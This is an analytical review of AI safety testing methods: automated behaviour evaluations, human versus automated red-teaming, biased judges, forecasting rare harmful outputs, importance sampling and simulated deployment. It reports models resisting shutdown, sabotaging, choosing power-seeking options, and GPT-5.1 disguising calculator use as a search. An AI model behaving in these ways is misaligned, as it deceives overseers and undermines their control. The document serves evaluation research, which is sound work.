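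The researchers tested 16 models for four behaviours: encouraging delusions, carrying out sabotage when told to, resisting shutdown, and favouring themselves when supposed to be neutral. They ran three sets of 100 scenarios for each pairing of model and behaviour, or 19,200 conversations in all, and took only a few days to design and generate the tests. When people complained vaguely about flattery after the GPT-4o update, a tool like this could have measured it within a week.

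To check that Bloom works, Gupta and colleagues instructed models to show ten odd habits and compared them with ordinary versions. Bloom told the two apart for nine of the habits. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did just as much. This is good evidence that Bloom can measure a behaviour, but not that it can discover one, because the researchers gave Bloom the same description of each habit that they had used to create it.

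The choice of model for each stage also affects the test. When different models wrote questions to detect political bias, GPT-5's were mostly neutral, while Grok 4 wrote the most with a Democratic slant. GPT-5 barely brought out one of the planted habits, a growing peppiness, when it played the user. The gap between the altered and ordinary models was about one point, compared with about six when other models played the user. Someone who used only GPT-5 in that role might have concluded that the habit hardly existed.

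Gupta and colleagues say Bloom is less suitable when the judge has to score answers for objective correctness. It is therefore better suited to testing whether a chatbot flatters patients than whether it gives them the right dose.

### Do automated attackers beat people?

On some fixed tests, automated attacks succeed more often than manual ones. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 security challenges on Crucible, a site run by the researchers' own company, Dreadnode. People who used automation on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand.

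Participants chose their own method, so some of the gap probably reflects who chose to automate. People who can write an attack program are likely to know more about security and to be more determined. The researchers' sorting rules could also have widened the gap. They labelled sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual, so a visitor who gave up after three tries counted as a manual failure. More than half of the "automated" cases also included manual work, and these mixed cases succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the purely automated ones. People were still faster on some of the creative challenges, sometimes five times as fast.

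Other evidence points the opposite way. A review quoted in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a study that used HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests. Human attackers succeeded on 51.7% of requests against one defended model, while a combination of automated attacks succeeded on 8.3%. Against another, the figures were 75.4% and 10.0%. People had a particular advantage with harassment and bullying. The results may depend on which automated attacks the study included, and a stronger generator could narrow the gap. But a company relying only on the automated attacks would have thought both defences were fairly good.

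### Searching a list and adding to it

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, published in September 2026, accepts that automation often wins benchmark comparisons but disputes the conclusions drawn from this. A benchmark fixes the harms, attacks and settings in advance, so it measures how efficiently an attacker searches a given threat model. Small groups of developers wrote most of the standard benchmarks, mostly working in English and with American or British law in mind. The note uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the people a threat model considers and the people who use the system.

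It therefore proposes scoring evaluators on both how efficiently they search within a stated threat model and how quickly they find kinds of harm that nobody has catalogued. Suppose one team finds 90 of the 100 failures on an existing list and adds nothing to it, while another finds 40 and identifies two kinds of harm missing from the list. A benchmark would rank the first team higher and give the second no credit for its additions.

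The proposal rests mainly on argument and examples from other fields. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems by their mathematics, but a 1993 survey of cash-machine fraud traced almost all of it to faulty implementation and human procedures. Manufacturers calibrated blood-oxygen monitors mostly on light-skinned people, and a 2020 study found that the monitors missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. In both cases the tests were sound for what they covered. The examples make a similar gap in AI testing plausible, but they can't show how large it is.

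The note's small experiment with harmful requests in six languages supports the premise that tests in English miss failures. It doesn't test the two axes, because no human red-teamers took part and the requests, which were translated from an existing English list, couldn't reveal a new kind of harm. Software could translate the requests and judge the answers once a person had decided to add Yoruba.

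The people who choose the languages and risks appear to matter more than the people who write each probe. But machine translation loses slang, euphemisms and religious references, so native speakers may find failures that translated requests don't reveal. A benchmark built from the queries of 155 African experts showed that English-centred tests overstate how safe models are in other languages.

According to the note, incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, so harms to people outside English-speaking countries are less likely to be recorded. If a company updated its list of risks faster in response to user reports, it would therefore mostly improve coverage of the groups that companies already hear from.

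The weakest step in the note's argument is the claim that automation can't identify a missing category. That is true of software that only searches the list it receives, but a language model can also suggest additions. Perez and colleagues, for example, had a model come up with groups of people and then found which ones the chatbot discussed most offensively. These groups were new entries under a known heading, bias, so they don't refute the claim. According to the note, the claim would be refuted if an automated attacker limited to an English-centred list found harms specific to other cultures as often as people from those cultures do, but the note doesn't include this test.

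Scoring the second axis would also be hard. An evaluator could split fraud into five subtypes and claim five discoveries, so someone would have to judge which additions were really new and how much they mattered.

### The judge as a second selector

The judge's scores also guide the generator, so if the judge can't detect a kind of failure, the findings omit it and the generator soon stops writing probes for it.

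Suppose half the probes in the first round try to provoke insults and half try to get bad advice, and each kind produces a failure 10% of the time. The judge recognises 90% of the insults but only 10% of the bad advice, so it reports nine insults for every piece of bad advice. If the generator then writes each kind of probe in proportion to its reward, the ratio in the reports rises to 81 to 1 in the second round and 729 to 1 in the third, even though both kinds of probe still produce failures 10% of the time.

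False alarms are easier to correct, because people can check the flagged answers. Samvelyan and colleagues had human experts check answers to prompts meant to get help with cyberattacks. The automated judge had counted every prompt in the grid as a success on all four targets, while the experts agreed on 80% to 94% of them. Perez and colleagues consider missed failures the worse problem. They suggest lowering the score at which an answer counts as harmful, which catches more failures but also raises more false alarms.

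A judge can also share the target's mistakes. When Samvelyan and colleagues used their grid to find trivia questions that a small model got wrong, they compared its answers with those of a larger model from the same family. If both gave the same wrong answer, the error probably went unrecorded. Anthropic has similarly warned that Petri's judges are often based on the same models it tests and may favour certain styles of answer (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Petri 2.0 used judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which should reduce favouritism but won't catch a failure that all three miss.

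The usual way to check a judge is to compare its scores with people's. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 conversations by hand, and their best judge's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But the 40 conversations covered 12 behaviours, about three each, so a judge could do badly on one behaviour without lowering the overall correlation much.

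Petri directs human reviewers to the conversations that the judge rated most concerning. This saves time, but reviewers then mostly read what the judge has already flagged. To find failures the judge missed, they would have to read a random sample of the conversations it passed. If 1% of those contained a missed failure, a reviewer would need to read about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding one. Petri 2.0 produced only 362 conversations for each model, so the reviewer would have to read most of them.

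## Estimating failures too rare for a test to show

A reviewer who reads 300 conversations has a 95% chance of seeing a mistake that occurs in 1% of conversations. But some failures occur once in a million answers. A tester with an ordinary budget will almost certainly see none of these, while a popular chatbot could produce them every day.

The figure of 300 comes from the rule of three, a shortcut for interpreting a test with no failures. Suppose a tester runs n independent probes and they all come out clean. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the rate q at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

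(1−q)^n = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1−q) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When q is small, ln(1−q) is very close to −q, so

q ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 clean probes, the failure rate could therefore still be about 0.3%. At that rate, a billion requests would produce three million failures.

For a failure that occurs once in a million answers, the numbers look like this:

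| Answers | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63.2% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95.0% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | Almost 100% |

Three million probes would cost about $2.6 million, at 5 cents for each answer and 82 cents for an AI judge's verdict on it, and the tester would have to run them again for the next version of the model. Language models answer billions of queries a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Developers who want to know about rare failures before users encounter them therefore have to estimate from much smaller tests how often the failures occur.

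### Rare queries, rare answers and failures without a name

A failure can be rare because hardly anyone sends the query that causes it. A chatbot might give a dangerous dose every time someone asks about a certain drug for a patient with a certain kidney disease, but only one user in a million asks this. A failure can also be a rare answer to a common query. Many people ask how much paracetamol they can take, and the chatbot might give a wrong answer once in a million tries. Repeating the paracetamol question millions of times would expose that wrong answer, but it would not reveal the kidney dosing error.

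Other failures are missing from test results because nobody has named them, so no judge has instructions to count them. These failures may not be rare in ordinary use.

Researchers can estimate how often rare queries and rare answers cause a failure they have already defined. An automated search can also find queries that cause failures, but it doesn't show how often anyone would send them.

### Forecasting from the highest elicitation probabilities

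Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, start with elicitation probability, the chance that a query produces a particular unwanted behaviour when the model answers it once. A query that fails once in 1,000 answers and one that fails once in a billion will both look safe if a tester asks each of them once. But the first is far more likely to fail when asked again, and the elicitation probabilities of queries like it can be used to estimate how high the probability is likely to be for the worst query in a larger sample.

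Jones and colleagues make a forecast in five steps:

1. Draw between 100 and 1,000 queries at random from some source.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, p.
3. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score at least ψ.
5. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n should reach, by setting S to 1/n.

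Solving for the score and converting it back to a probability gives

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach the higher scores. (The paper prints the first formula with the wrong sign in front of b.)

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events. For many kinds of data, the distribution of the highest value in a large sample approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the shape called Gumbel, which produces a straight line in its upper tail. They justify this partly by arguing that picking the worst of n queries is a bit like training a model for longer, which reduces its errors predictably. This argument is fairly loose, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

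As a simplified example with two points instead of ten, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has one of at least 0.1%. Under the formula, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by 0.75. The last column shows the result if the second measurement is 0.2% instead.

| Queries | Forecast for the worst query | Forecast if the second measurement is 0.2% |
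|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | 1.5% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | 5.9% |
| 1 million | 5.4% | 14.8% |

Doubling one measurement nearly triples the forecast for 100,000 queries. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity, but the ten highest scores in a small sample still depend a lot on luck.

### How close the forecasts came

To study misuse, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a model write 100,000 queries about each, meant to get another model to explain how to make or handle it. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training. To study misaligned actions, they generated about 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding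 shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. In this second test, the rare queries are the sets of instructions that make the model choose the bad option.

They forecast three quantities: the elicitation probability of the worst query, the share of queries above a chosen threshold, and the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers every query once. They compared each forecast with the result from the larger sample. As a baseline, they also made forecasts by fitting a bell curve to all the scores. The table shows the typical factor by which a forecast was too high or too low, converted from the average logarithmic errors they report.

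| What they forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst query | 47 | 235 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
| Misuse: at least one harmful answer | 19 | 333 |
| Misaligned actions: worst instructions | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned actions: share of instructions above a threshold | 11 | 12,500 |

The bell curve does badly because it mostly describes typical queries, and a small error in the tail becomes a huge error in how many queries reach it. Focusing on the top ten works better, but its average error is still large, at a factor of 47. Forecasts for the worst misuse query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If the average covers these same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

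Increasing the sample from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the typical error by a factor of about five. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method's forecast for the worst misuse query was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. A forecast that is too low is the more serious error because it can lead a developer to release an unsafe model, whereas one that is too high mostly results in extra testing.

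Most of the misuse results measure the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which software can calculate directly from the model's output probabilities. This understates the real risk, because a model can give the same information in many other words. The researchers therefore ran a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and looking for a keyword anywhere in the answer. The typical error was only a factor of 1.5. When the keyword's probability on the worst query was below 50% in the small sample but above 50% in the larger one, the forecast was correctly above 50% three-quarters of the time. The error was smaller partly because these probabilities were much higher to begin with, which left less room to be wrong by a large factor.

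The longest forecasts for the worst query went from 100 queries to 90,000, nearly three orders of magnitude. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a million would span three orders of magnitude, and forecasting to a billion would span six. Jones and colleagues argue that this is only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic graph. But nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far, and checking would require the huge test that the method is meant to avoid.

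Testers can also use the forecasts to choose probes. In one experiment, the researchers forecast whether they would find a worse query by spending a fixed budget on many queries from a cheap model or on fewer from an expensive one. They chose correctly in 63% of 223 settings, a modest gain over the 54% they would have got by always making the more common choice. They were right 79% of the time when the two options' actual results differed more than a hundredfold, which is when the choice mattered most.

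*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes a model so that the same method forecasts its risk more accurately. The developer would then have better grounds for deciding whether to release the model, though it wouldn't necessarily be safer.

### Borrowing answers from a less safe model

Measuring elicitation probability by asking the same question repeatedly takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a test can miss when it takes only one answer per request. The researchers gave five fairly small open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. They first took each model's most likely answer, then sampled 10,000 answers per request.

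| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with a harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An AI judge scored the answers, and even rare scoring errors add up over so many tries. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, a model that always answered safely would still appear to fail on about 63% of the requests. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge wrongly flags answers less often than that, at least for Olmo, so most of the increase for the weaker models is probably real.

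To estimate these small probabilities with fewer answers, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They make a less safe version of the model and take the answers from that substitute, which gives harmful ones far more often. They then correct for the difference. If x₁ to x_k are the substitute's answers, the estimate is

risk = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

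Here h is 1 if the judge calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise, p is the probability that the original model would write that exact answer, and q is the probability that the substitute would. The ratio p/q is the answer's weight, so an answer that the substitute is 1,000 times as likely to write as the original has a weight of 1/1,000.

Suppose a model can give only two harmful answers, A and B, to some query.

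| Answer | Original model | Substitute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer A | 0.006% | 30% | 0.0002 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.004% | 10% | 0.0004 |
| Safe answer | 99.99% | 60% | 1.67 |

In 100 answers from the substitute, we should expect 30 of A and 10 of B. The estimate is then (30 × 0.0002 + 10 × 0.0004)/100 = 0.0001, or 0.01%, which is the original model's true risk. A tester who sampled 100 answers from the original model instead would see no failure 99% of the time.

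The last weight shows why the judge has to be so reliable. If the judge wrongly flags one safe answer out of the 100, the estimate rises by 1.67/100, or about 1.7 percentage points, which is more than 160 times the true risk.

Angell and colleagues make the substitute by shifting the original model's internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers while it writes. A larger shift produces more of these answers but makes them less like the ones the original would give, so the weights vary more and the estimate gets noisier. To limit this, the researchers can blend the substitute's word probabilities with the original's or switch back to the original after the first few words. They use a tenth of the requests to choose the settings.

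The method matched the estimates from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate a risk of about one in 10,000. The researchers also applied it to sycophancy and hallucination, using 20 leading questions for each. The reduction in answers needed was again larger for the rarer behaviour, sycophancy.

These comparisons don't show how well the method works for much rarer failures. The reference figures came from 10,000 direct answers, in which a one-in-10,000 failure would appear only once on average. The researchers also left out the queries for which direct sampling found no failures, which are the ones where a tester would most need the method. The paper gives one estimate of five in a trillion, which nobody could check by sampling. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial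 models without the developer's help.

### When the substitute misses a harmful answer

Suppose the substitute in the example still writes answer A 30% of the time but now writes B only once in 100,000 answers. B's weight rises to 4, because the original writes it four times as often as the substitute. In 999 out of 1,000 tests of 100 answers each, B won't appear, and the estimate will be around 0.006%, which is 40% too low. In the remaining test, B adds 4/100 to the estimate, raising it to about 4%, or 400 times the true rate. The average over all the tests is exactly right, but a tester who runs only one will almost always get an estimate that is too low.

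If B accounted for 90% of the original's harmful answers instead of 40%, the usual estimate would be ten times too low. If the substitute could never produce B, sampling more answers would not correct the error.

The usual results wouldn't look wrong either. Every harmful answer the tester sees is A, with the same small weight, so the estimate appears stable. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage and warn that testers can't rule it out using the weights of the answers they have seen.

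Blending in the original model's probabilities guarantees that the substitute can write anything the original can, but it does little to limit the weights of long answers. If half of each word's probability comes from the original, the weight of a 20-word answer could still reach 2^20, or about a million. Switching to the original after a few words helps, because the two models' probabilities can then differ at fewer steps. The problem may be harder for agents, whose work can run to thousands of words.

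Yang and colleagues try to reduce under-coverage by retraining the substitute with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. Training also needs a signal that points towards the failure before any failure has occurred. If the failure is an agent deleting important data, the signal could be the probability of any delete command. A signal that is too broad is safer than one that is too narrow, because the broad one wastes samples on harmless deletions while the narrow one can leave out some of the ways to fail.

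For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included. The events were simple, such as whether a particular word appears in the text, and the models had at most 2.6 billion parameters. Checking the estimates takes an enormous number of direct samples, which limits the size of the models researchers can study. The results are good evidence that importance sampling can sample very rare events, but they don't show that it can find every way a large model might give dangerous advice.

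### The 2024 forerunner

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used importance sampling to study rare queries instead of rare answers. They fed random text to very small models that always choose the most likely next token (a word or part of one), and estimated how often each model would output a particular token. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. The researchers measured these by running each model on about 4.3 billion random texts, but limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs.

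Two of their methods searched for texts that produced the token and reweighted the results. Two others, without searching, measured the model's internal activity on ordinary texts and extrapolated to the rare event. The search methods did better, but Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because searching can fail completely. Their example is a model that applies SHA-256, a standard hash function that turns any text into a scrambled code of fixed length. Finding an input that gives a chosen output would be practically impossible, but we can calculate how often that output should occur by treating the function as random.

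When the search finds nothing, it returns an estimate of zero, which a developer could mistake for evidence of safety. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) propose a way to score such estimates, because the scores in earlier work were undefined at zero. They also found that the best method depends on which errors matter more. A method that tends to overestimate did worse when errors in both directions counted equally, but could score best when underestimates were penalized heavily. Some overestimation would usually be acceptable for a failure that could kill someone.

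### A forecast describes the queries in the sample

All these methods estimate how often a model fails on some set of queries. If the sample leaves out a group of users, the estimate does too, no matter how careful the calculation is.

Suppose a model fails on one English query in a million and one Hausa query in 1,000. If it receives a billion queries, 0.5% of them in Hausa and the rest in English, it will fail about 6,000 times, and 5,000 of those failures will affect Hausa speakers. A tester who samples only English queries will forecast about 1,000 failures. More English queries will make the forecast more precise but won't bring it closer to 6,000.

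Even small differences in wording can matter. Angell and colleagues had a model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning the same. For one request, the estimated risk on Llama 3.1 8B went from about one in eight million to 28%. To check the estimates, they took 100 of the original requests and the rewording of each with the highest estimated risk, and sampled 100 answers to every one. Llama gave a harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the reworded ones. An estimate for one wording can be very different from the risk when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words.

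The same researchers used 30% of the rewordings to forecast the worst risk among the other 70%, and report that the forecasts were reliable. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly all of the 309 requests must have had versions in both groups. The forecasts were therefore mostly for new wordings of requests they had already tested, which is much easier than forecasting for new subjects.

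Jones and colleagues likewise drew their small and large samples from the same generator, so their results show the effect of changing the number of queries but not the kind. They point out that attackers can adapt to a model and that people may start using it in new ways. A forecast based on jailbreaks from Reddit or questions from an expert benchmark would describe what happens with more queries of the same kind.

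*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) studies excessively long and repetitive answers. Its method needs only a model's answers, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. It estimates a small probability in stages. For example, if one prompt in ten produces a fairly long answer, and one in ten of those produces a very long one, the chance of a very long answer is 1%. The prompts come from a mathematical procedure for choosing random tokens, not from users. The estimates varied substantially with how the procedure was set up, and Eshra and colleagues explicitly warn against reading them as rates in real use. The estimates are still useful for comparing models on the same prompts.

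### Replaying real conversations

A developer can avoid much of this bias by sampling what people have actually asked. Researchers at OpenAI do this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). They take real ChatGPT conversations, remove the last answer and have an unreleased model write a new one. AI judges then count 20 kinds of bad behaviour, and the researchers use these counts to forecast the model's behaviour after release. Once the model is released, they check the forecasts by using the same judges on real traffic.

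OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. The simulation's predicted rates of behaviours were off by a median factor of 1.5. When the rate of a behaviour changed by at least half between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. In the categories that allowed a comparison, it scored 92%, against 54% for OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before. Prompts chosen because they once caused a failure are evidently a poor guide to how common the problem will be.

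The simulation wasn't clearly better overall than assuming each behaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. It did better mainly when rates changed a lot, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, mostly because the simulated software differed from the real product. Without such differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The mix of queries apparently didn't change enough between these models to make the forecasts much worse, though a product with major new abilities could change it more.

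The sample is also limited to people who let OpenAI use their data, and it leaves out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. It would miss, for example, a question about an embarrassing symptom asked in a temporary chat. Outsiders can't get even this sample, but Williams and colleagues tried the method on 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, so an old public sample can still be useful for fairly common failures.

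The rule of three applies again to rare failures. OpenAI says the simulation method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for it, which is importance sampling. Suppose 1% of conversations are about medicines and a tester takes half the sample from them. Each failure in a medicine conversation then gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each failure elsewhere gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The tester can concentrate on dangerous subjects and still get an unbiased estimate of the overall failure rate.

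Reweighting works only if every conversation has some chance of selection and the tester knows that chance. Nobody knows how likely a forum user or bounty hunter was to try a given attack, so a tester can't reweight their probes to estimate how often a failure will happen. The probes can still show that the failure exists.

### Failures that nobody has named

Forecasting and importance sampling both require a judge to decide whether an answer shows a particular behaviour. If nobody has described the behaviour, the judge cannot check for it. A tester could then collect a billion answers to users in every country and still report no failures of that kind.

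Replaying conversations helps somewhat, because a reviewer can read the new answers without a fixed list of problems in mind. OpenAI uses an AI auditor as the reviewer. In the conversations they studied, Williams and colleagues know of only one significant new kind of misbehaviour, which they call calculator hacking. GPT-5.1 used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. When they later ran the auditor on a simulation of that release, it found the problem, so OpenAI could have known about it in advance.

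That is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common. With the later GPT-5.4, it occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 answers. For that release, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic, and the auditor found none. The rule of three gives the same limit for 100,000 conversations in which the auditor finds no failures, if it recognises every failure. If it recognises only one in ten, the limit is ten times higher.

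Nobody can measure how many kinds of failure that nobody has named an auditor misses, because that would require a list of them. Testers can plant made-up kinds of misbehaviour among the answers and count how many the auditor reports, but people have to think of those kinds too. An auditor who reads one answer at a time could also miss a harm that builds up over months, even if it affects thousands of people.

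## A simulation of four ways to spend one limited budget

Users sometimes report failures that no auditor was looking for, but someone has to decide which reports to investigate. In *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) simulated a supervisory body that receives more reports about AI models than it can process. Two of the three work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

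The simulation covers reports that people have already made, so it applies to the choice of probes only by analogy. A supervisor with a full inbox and a tester with a small budget both have to leave most things unexamined. But the supervisor can read what harm is alleged before deciding whether to investigate, whereas the tester has to run a probe to find out whether it reveals anything.

### Scoring the reports

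In the simulation, community platforms send 25 reports a month, crowdsourcing projects send 12 and experts send five. The community platforms are a bit like selection by popularity and the experts are a bit like expert curation, but nothing in the model resembles automated generation. The supervisor has enough resources to process about 21 of the 42 reports, assuming each needs the average amount.

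Two of the four policies use a priority score:

priority = log(1 + accessibility × damage)

Damage is how much harm the problem could do, and accessibility is roughly how easily someone could bring it about.

Suppose a specialist reports that a model can help plan an attack on a water supply. The damage is 500, and the accessibility is 0.2 because few people could carry out the plan. Suppose also that a forum user reports that a chatbot gives tenants wrong advice about eviction. The damage here is 100, and the accessibility is 0.9.

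| Report | Accessibility × damage | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Water supply | 100 | 4.62 |
| Eviction advice | 90 | 4.51 |

The water supply goes first. If the supervisor had put its accessibility at 0.15, its priority would have been 4.33 and the eviction advice would have gone first, so a small change in a guess can reverse the order. Multiplying accessibility by damage, without taking the logarithm, would give the same ranking, because a logarithm always rises with the number inside it.

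The score also leaves out how long a report takes to investigate. If the water supply takes ten days and the eviction advice takes one, the supervisor could investigate ten reports like the eviction one in the time it spends on the water supply.

### What each policy processed

The researchers ran the simulation 100 times for each policy and measured the average potential damage of the reports that the supervisor processed.

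| Policy | Average damage | Compared with arrival order |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival order | 181 | 1.0 |
| Random choice | 205 | 1.1 |
| Highest priority first | 559 | 3.1 |
| Priority with diversity across risk types | 458 | 2.5 |

Neither of the first two policies depends on damage, so the gap between them roughly shows how large a difference can arise for other reasons. The gap between those two and the priority policies is much larger. Adding diversity lowers the average by 18% but keeps 73% of the gain over arrival order.

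Both priority policies shifted attention towards experts' reports and away from the broader problems that the community reported. Diversity across risk types doesn't guarantee diversity across sources, because when an expert and a forum user report the same type of risk, the expert's report will usually score higher.

The average measures how severe the processed reports were, not how much harm the supervisor prevented. A supervisor who processed one report with a damage of 600 would score higher than one who processed 20 with an average damage of 500. The priority policies also sort reports by nearly the same quantity, so they were almost certain to score well.

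### When ignored sources stop reporting

Cebrian and colleagues also modelled how the supervisor's choices affect later reports. Sources send fewer reports when the supervisor ignores them, while neglected risks recur and prompt new reports. The supervisor's choices one month therefore affect what it sees the next, and can leave it with a skewed picture of the risks.

Discouragement reduces the community's reports, and recurring problems increase them. The paper does not state the rates it used for these two effects, and the result depends heavily on them. Suppose the community starts with 25 reports a month. If discouragement cuts its reports by 10% a month and recurring problems add 5%, it will send about 13 a month after a year. If we swap the two rates, it will send about 42.

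In the first case, the supervisor might conclude that the community's problems are going away, although they are getting more common. The second case is less misleading, since the number of reports keeps growing until somebody notices. Which case is more realistic depends on why people report. Someone who wants a refund may keep complaining, whereas a volunteer who never gets a reply will probably stop reporting.

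### How much of the result was in the inputs

In the simulation, the researchers assumed that experts report the most serious harms. The main text gives typical damage levels of 100 for community reports, 200 for crowdsourced reports and 500 for expert reports, while the supplement gives 100, 150 and 250. If these are averages, the mean across all incoming reports is 176 with the first set and 132 with the second. Taking reports in the order they arrive should give an average near the mean, and it gave 181. The researchers therefore probably used the first set, which has the larger gap between expert reports and the others.

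A simplified version shows how much the result depends on this assumption. In it, every report has its source's average damage, and all are equally accessible and take the same resources to process. The supervisor can process 21 of them.

| Source | Reports received | Processed in arrival order, on average | Processed by priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community | 25 | 12.5 | 4 |
| Crowdsourced | 12 | 6 | 12 |
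| Expert | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |

The community's share of processed reports drops from 60% to 19%. If all three sources reported equally grave harms, the priority policy would process the same mix as arrival order. So the shift towards experts follows directly from assuming that their reports are graver. (The full simulation must also let damage vary within each source, because the priority policy's average of 559 is higher than the experts' 500.)

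The experts in the simulation also never report problems with privacy, misinformation or bias. This assumption might suit specialists in weapons or cyber attacks, but it is wrong about experts in general. For example, researchers wrote the 58,492 questions about stereotypes in the BBQ benchmark. In the simulation, only the sources with lower damage can report bias, so a policy that favours high damage will tend to neglect it.

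The assumption about the community is also doubtful. Attacks collected from real forums got low risk scores partly because of how the researchers calculated the scores. A forum user who describes a relative's suicide after months of talking to a chatbot is reporting a harm as grave as any that most experts will report.

### The check on ChatGPT conversations

Cebrian and colleagues tested their findings on several real datasets. The largest holds more than a million ChatGPT conversations, of which they treated 152,296 as toxic. Reading those at a minute each would take about 2,500 hours, which supports the premise that a supervisor could be overwhelmed.

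The check is much weaker support for the results because it compares only two policies and uses toxicity scores to stand in for both the damage a conversation could do and the cost of processing it. A policy that puts the most toxic conversations first will process more toxic conversations, whatever the data look like.

Toxicity is also a poor measure of damage. Toxicity-scoring software mainly detects insults, threats and sexual language. A filthy joke between friends can score high, while a polite, confident answer that doubles a child's medicine dose would score close to zero. Choosing what to investigate by these scores would favour the failures that are easiest to recognise, which is the bias the researchers were warning about.

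A better check would be to take a few hundred real reports, have doctors, lawyers and security specialists rate the harm in each without knowing who sent it, and see whether experts' reports describe more serious harm. The researchers could then run the same simulation with measured inputs.

### What survives the objections

A priority policy will process a larger share of some sources' reports whenever there are more reports than the supervisor can process and the supervisor rates those sources' reports as graver on average. This holds whether the ratings are right or wrong. The simulation doesn't measure how much a real supervisor would neglect ordinary users.

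If the ratings are right, this is mostly what we would want, for the same reason it can make sense to assign scarce experts to weapons tests. But as with any severity weighting, wrong ratings are hard to discover, because the supervisor rarely investigates reports it rated low, and discouraged sources may stop sending reports.

One remedy that displaces few other reports is to reserve some places for reports chosen at random. Suppose the supervisor fills 17 of its 21 monthly places by priority and draws the other four from the 25 reports left over. Four of those 25 would have got a place on priority alone, so about 40 of the 48 reports drawn in a year would otherwise have been ignored. If each of those 40 has a one in ten chance of being severe, the supervisor has about a 98.5% chance of finding at least one severe report among them. Three or four reports with higher scores would lose their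 places each month.

The simulation shows that the feedback loop could plausibly happen, but whether it does is untested. Testing it would require data on how people respond to being ignored.

### Experiments that do fix the budget

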